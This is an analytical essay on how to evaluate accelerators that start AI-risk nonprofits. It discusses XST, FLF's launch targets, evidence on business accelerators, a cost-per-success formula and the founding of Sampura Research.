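One of the six was the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which builds up academic work on AI law and policy. It received $846,265, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy AI Law Field Building*. Vista's subject is close to the pilot's, and XST had also been planning a proposal to attract lawyers to AI policy. But a shared subject and sponsor don't establish that either idea led to Vista. On the public evidence, XST's external result is one pilot that had funding and two founders, and its outcome is unknown.

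The team is easier to trace. Snodin stepped back from his role, though he said this was not why XST changed direction. Araujo and another member, Jam Kraprayoon, moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that Rethink Priorities sponsored. When a reader asked why the staff list no longer showed anyone under existential security, a staff member replied in a comment below Rethink Priorities' annual summary (2023) that the former team was working "under a new banner".

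Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support (2024)* (2024) still lists Existential Security among the programmes that a $2.1 million grant would support. Anyone who judged XST from that grant could have thought its incubation work was continuing.

### FLF's target and its record

FLF's target is three to five organisations a year for five years, or 15 to 25 in total. When Filan published his interview with Aguirre in February 2025, FLF had launched CARMA and taken over Wise Ancestors. As of late 2026, public records clearly tie only those two organisations to FLF. At the target rate, it should have added five to nine more in the 21 months after the interview.

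The true number could be higher, because FLF offered to help some of its 2025 fellows start organisations and a few of them may have done so. FLF's advertisement gives no starting date for the five-year target. If the five years began at the end of 2022, when FLF already had $25 million, it should have helped to create 12 to 20 organisations by the end of 2026. FLF would need many unannounced launches to have come close to that number.

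The target was unrealistic for such a small staff. At XST's rate of 2.5 staff-years per launch, launching three to five organisations a year would take eight to thirteen full-time people. FLF's two employees would have launched fewer than one a year, which is roughly what they achieved. FLF had enough money to hire more people, so it must have either preferred to grow slowly or struggled to recruit.

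FLF has since taken on other kinds of work that a count of new organisations doesn't measure. But without a new target, outsiders can't tell whether it changed its approach because it found a better method or because the old one was failing. Aguirre told Filan that FLF had no public list of the organisations it wanted to start.

A launch count also leaves out what people learn. Aguirre invited would-be founders to contact him or Josh Jacobson at FLF. Someone of the same name was the only LE project fellow to accept funding for a project. If they are the same person, the fellowship may have helped prepare Jacobson for work at a much richer incubator.

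### Accelerators with better data

The most careful studies of accelerators concern ordinary businesses. Start-Up Chile, a government programme that began in 2010, gives young companies cash and shared office space without taking shares. Some participants also win places in a more demanding part of the programme, with training, advice and regular progress reviews. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) used data on thousands of applicants and several hundred participants to separate the effect of this extra support from that of the money and offices.

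The researchers used regression discontinuity. Judges scored the applicants, and the programme took those with the highest scores. A company just above the cut-off is probably much like one just below it, so if the higher-scoring company does better afterwards, the programme is a likely reason. The researchers made this comparison separately for entry to the programme and for entry to the schooling. They found no evidence that cash and office space helped on their own, but companies that also received the schooling raised more money and grew larger than similar companies that narrowly missed it.

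This result gives some support to regular reviews like those in Constellation's Founders Residency, and suggests that seed money and office space alone may not be enough. But it applies most directly to companies near the cut-off, and winning a place may have impressed investors whether or not the founders learned anything. Also, Start-Up Chile selected companies that already existed, so the study provides little evidence about finding a founder for an idea.

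The outcomes transfer even less well. A company that attracts investors has at least persuaded somebody that it may make a profit, but a donation to a non-profit may only show that the donor and the accelerator share the same beliefs about AI.

No single accelerator for catastrophic risk has enough applicants to repeat the study, but several could run a similar one together. Most turn away people they would have been happy to admit. They could choose among these borderline applicants by lottery and follow everyone afterwards. Suppose 30% of those admitted start a lasting organisation, compared with 15% of those turned away. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 120 people in each group. Six programmes with two intakes a year and ten borderline applicants per intake would reach the total of 240 in two years, though the results would take longer.

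Ambitious Impact is a closer comparison because it starts non-profits. It estimates that about two in five of its charities match or exceed the most cost-effective ones in their field. Another two in five continue but stay small or do less good for the money, and one in five closes.

Outsiders can partly check a health charity's results, because the charity can count the people it reaches and researchers have already measured the benefits of many treatments. They can't check CARMA's results this way, because nobody knows how much a good risk assessment lowers the chance of a disaster. The closure rate probably carries over best to catastrophic risk projects, since founders fall out and money runs short in any field. The success rate carries over poorly, because nobody can establish which organisations working on catastrophic risk are the most cost-effective.

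Ambitious Impact also has fairly good evidence that its charities wouldn't have existed otherwise. Few of its 2021 participants brought their own idea, so most probably wouldn't have started those particular charities without the program. They might still have done useful work elsewhere, and their donors might have found other good charities.

### The cost of one more successful organisation

A donor can combine these considerations in a simple calculation:

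Cost per additional success = programme cost ÷ (launches × share that succeed × share that would not have existed otherwise)

XST's figures give a rough estimate of the first part. Rethink Priorities expected to spend $11.4 million in 2023 and had the equivalent of about 70 full-time staff, or roughly $163,000 per person. At that rate, 2.5 staff-years cost about $407,000. Adding the external project's initial funding of about $65,000 brings the total to around $470,000 for one launch.

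The other two inputs are guesses. The table keeps XST's cost per launch fixed and changes only those guesses, so its results are illustrative, not estimates of what XST achieved.

| | Hopeful | Middle | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per launch | $470,000 | $470,000 | $470,000 |
| Share that succeed | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Share that would not have existed otherwise | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Cost per additional success** | **$1.2 million** | **$2.4 million** | **$11.8 million** |

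The answer varies tenfold, even though the accelerator spends the same money and launches the same number of projects in every column. None of the percentages is absurd. The middle column uses Ambitious Impact's success rate, which may be too high for AI policy.

The two shares may also be related, because the founders most likely to succeed are often those who would have found money and advice elsewhere. Suppose an accelerator launches ten projects, of which five succeed and five would not have existed otherwise. The formula gives 2.5 additional successes. But if four of the five successful projects would have gone ahead anyway, the accelerator added only one success, and the cost per additional success is two and a half times the formula's estimate. The accelerator should therefore estimate what share of its successful projects, rather than of all its projects, would not have existed otherwise.

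An accelerator deserves only partial credit for a project that would have started later without it. If an organisation is useful for ten years and would have started two years later without the accelerator, that organisation might count as a fifth of an additional one.

The calculation also leaves out what other funders spend, which makes an accelerator look cheaper than it is. The small project in the earlier budget needed about $450,000 in its first year. If every project ran for three years at that cost, the total per launch would be about $1.8 million, most of it paid by other funders, and the cost per additional success would rise to $4.5 million even in the hopeful case.

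### Sampura Research

Sampura Research, a non-profit in London, received a large first grant without any visible help from an accelerator. Its founders, Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, came from Google DeepMind. They want to build better "judges", which are people, AI systems or combinations of the two that check whether an AI system has behaved correctly and as intended. They plan to compare judges on a public leaderboard and find out where human checking helps most.

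NDTV Profit reported in August 2026 that Sampura Research's founders had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. Their *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* describes an $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving, with $7 million for the first year and $4 million pledged. The amounts agree after rounding. The total is almost as much as Rethink Priorities expected to spend on all its work in 2023.

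The funder, Coefficient Giving, did part of an accelerator's job. Jain had asked it for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to return with a more ambitious proposal, according to Jake Mendel, who works on its technical AI safety grants. Neither account of Sampura's funding mentions an accelerator, which is fairly good evidence that none played an important part.

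An accelerator might still have helped Jain start sooner. He joined DeepMind's AI safety team in 2023. In 2024, he and his colleagues published a paper showing that people and AI systems together were better at finding weaknesses than AI systems alone, though the advantage was fairly small. Some colleagues lost interest, so Jain left the team and continued the work in his spare time, paying for some of the computing power himself. He didn't leave DeepMind until May 2026. Someone looking for neglected ideas with a committed researcher could perhaps have approached him a year or more earlier.

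Early advice might also have improved the plan. A reader of the founders' announcement asked how they would score questions of values on which reasonable people disagree, and pointed out that better judges could help companies make AI more capable as well as safer. An accelerator could have raised both points with the founders before they applied for the money. But Sampura may already have had good answers, and the reader raised the points for free, without an accelerator.

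Sampura shows that experienced specialists can obtain millions of dollars directly when a funder is eager to support their field. An accelerator is least likely to make a difference for these founders. Sampura is much weaker evidence about people without a record at a leading laboratory, or about causes with only one or two funders. The example also leaves out researchers who had an equally good idea but never contacted Coefficient Giving, and nobody knows how many there are.

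### Records to keep from the first day

An accelerator can't reconstruct most of this evidence later. Founders forget what they had planned to do, and people who didn't get in stop answering emails. It should start keeping these records before its first project:

- **Ideas.** The date when staff considered each idea, and why they pursued or dropped it. If other people start many of the dropped ideas within two years, the accelerator's own projects might have happened anyway. XST's list of twenty would allow a small test of this, although publishing the list may itself have prompted someone to act.
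- **Costs.** Staff time and money for each idea and founder search, including those that came to nothing.
- **Applicants.** Scores for everyone who applied, and what they were doing one, three and five years later. People who narrowly missed a place are especially useful for comparison.
- **Alternatives.** A dated statement from each founder, written before the accelerator offers help, about what they would otherwise do and how likely they are to start the project anyway. Funders should say what else they would do with the money.
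- **Other help.** Every grant, sponsor and important introduction, so that several organisations don't each take full credit.
- **Predictions.** What the project should achieve by a given date, what would count as failure, and what harm it might do.
- **Status.** Whether each project is still running, has merged, has changed its name or has closed, with the reason. The accelerator should update this every year, even after a project becomes independent.

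Founders have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the accelerator's help, because it may decide whether to fund them. An outside evaluator could collect their statements and withhold them from the accelerator until it has decided on funding. Some projects are too sensitive to describe in public, but the accelerator can still include them in its totals and show the evaluator the details.
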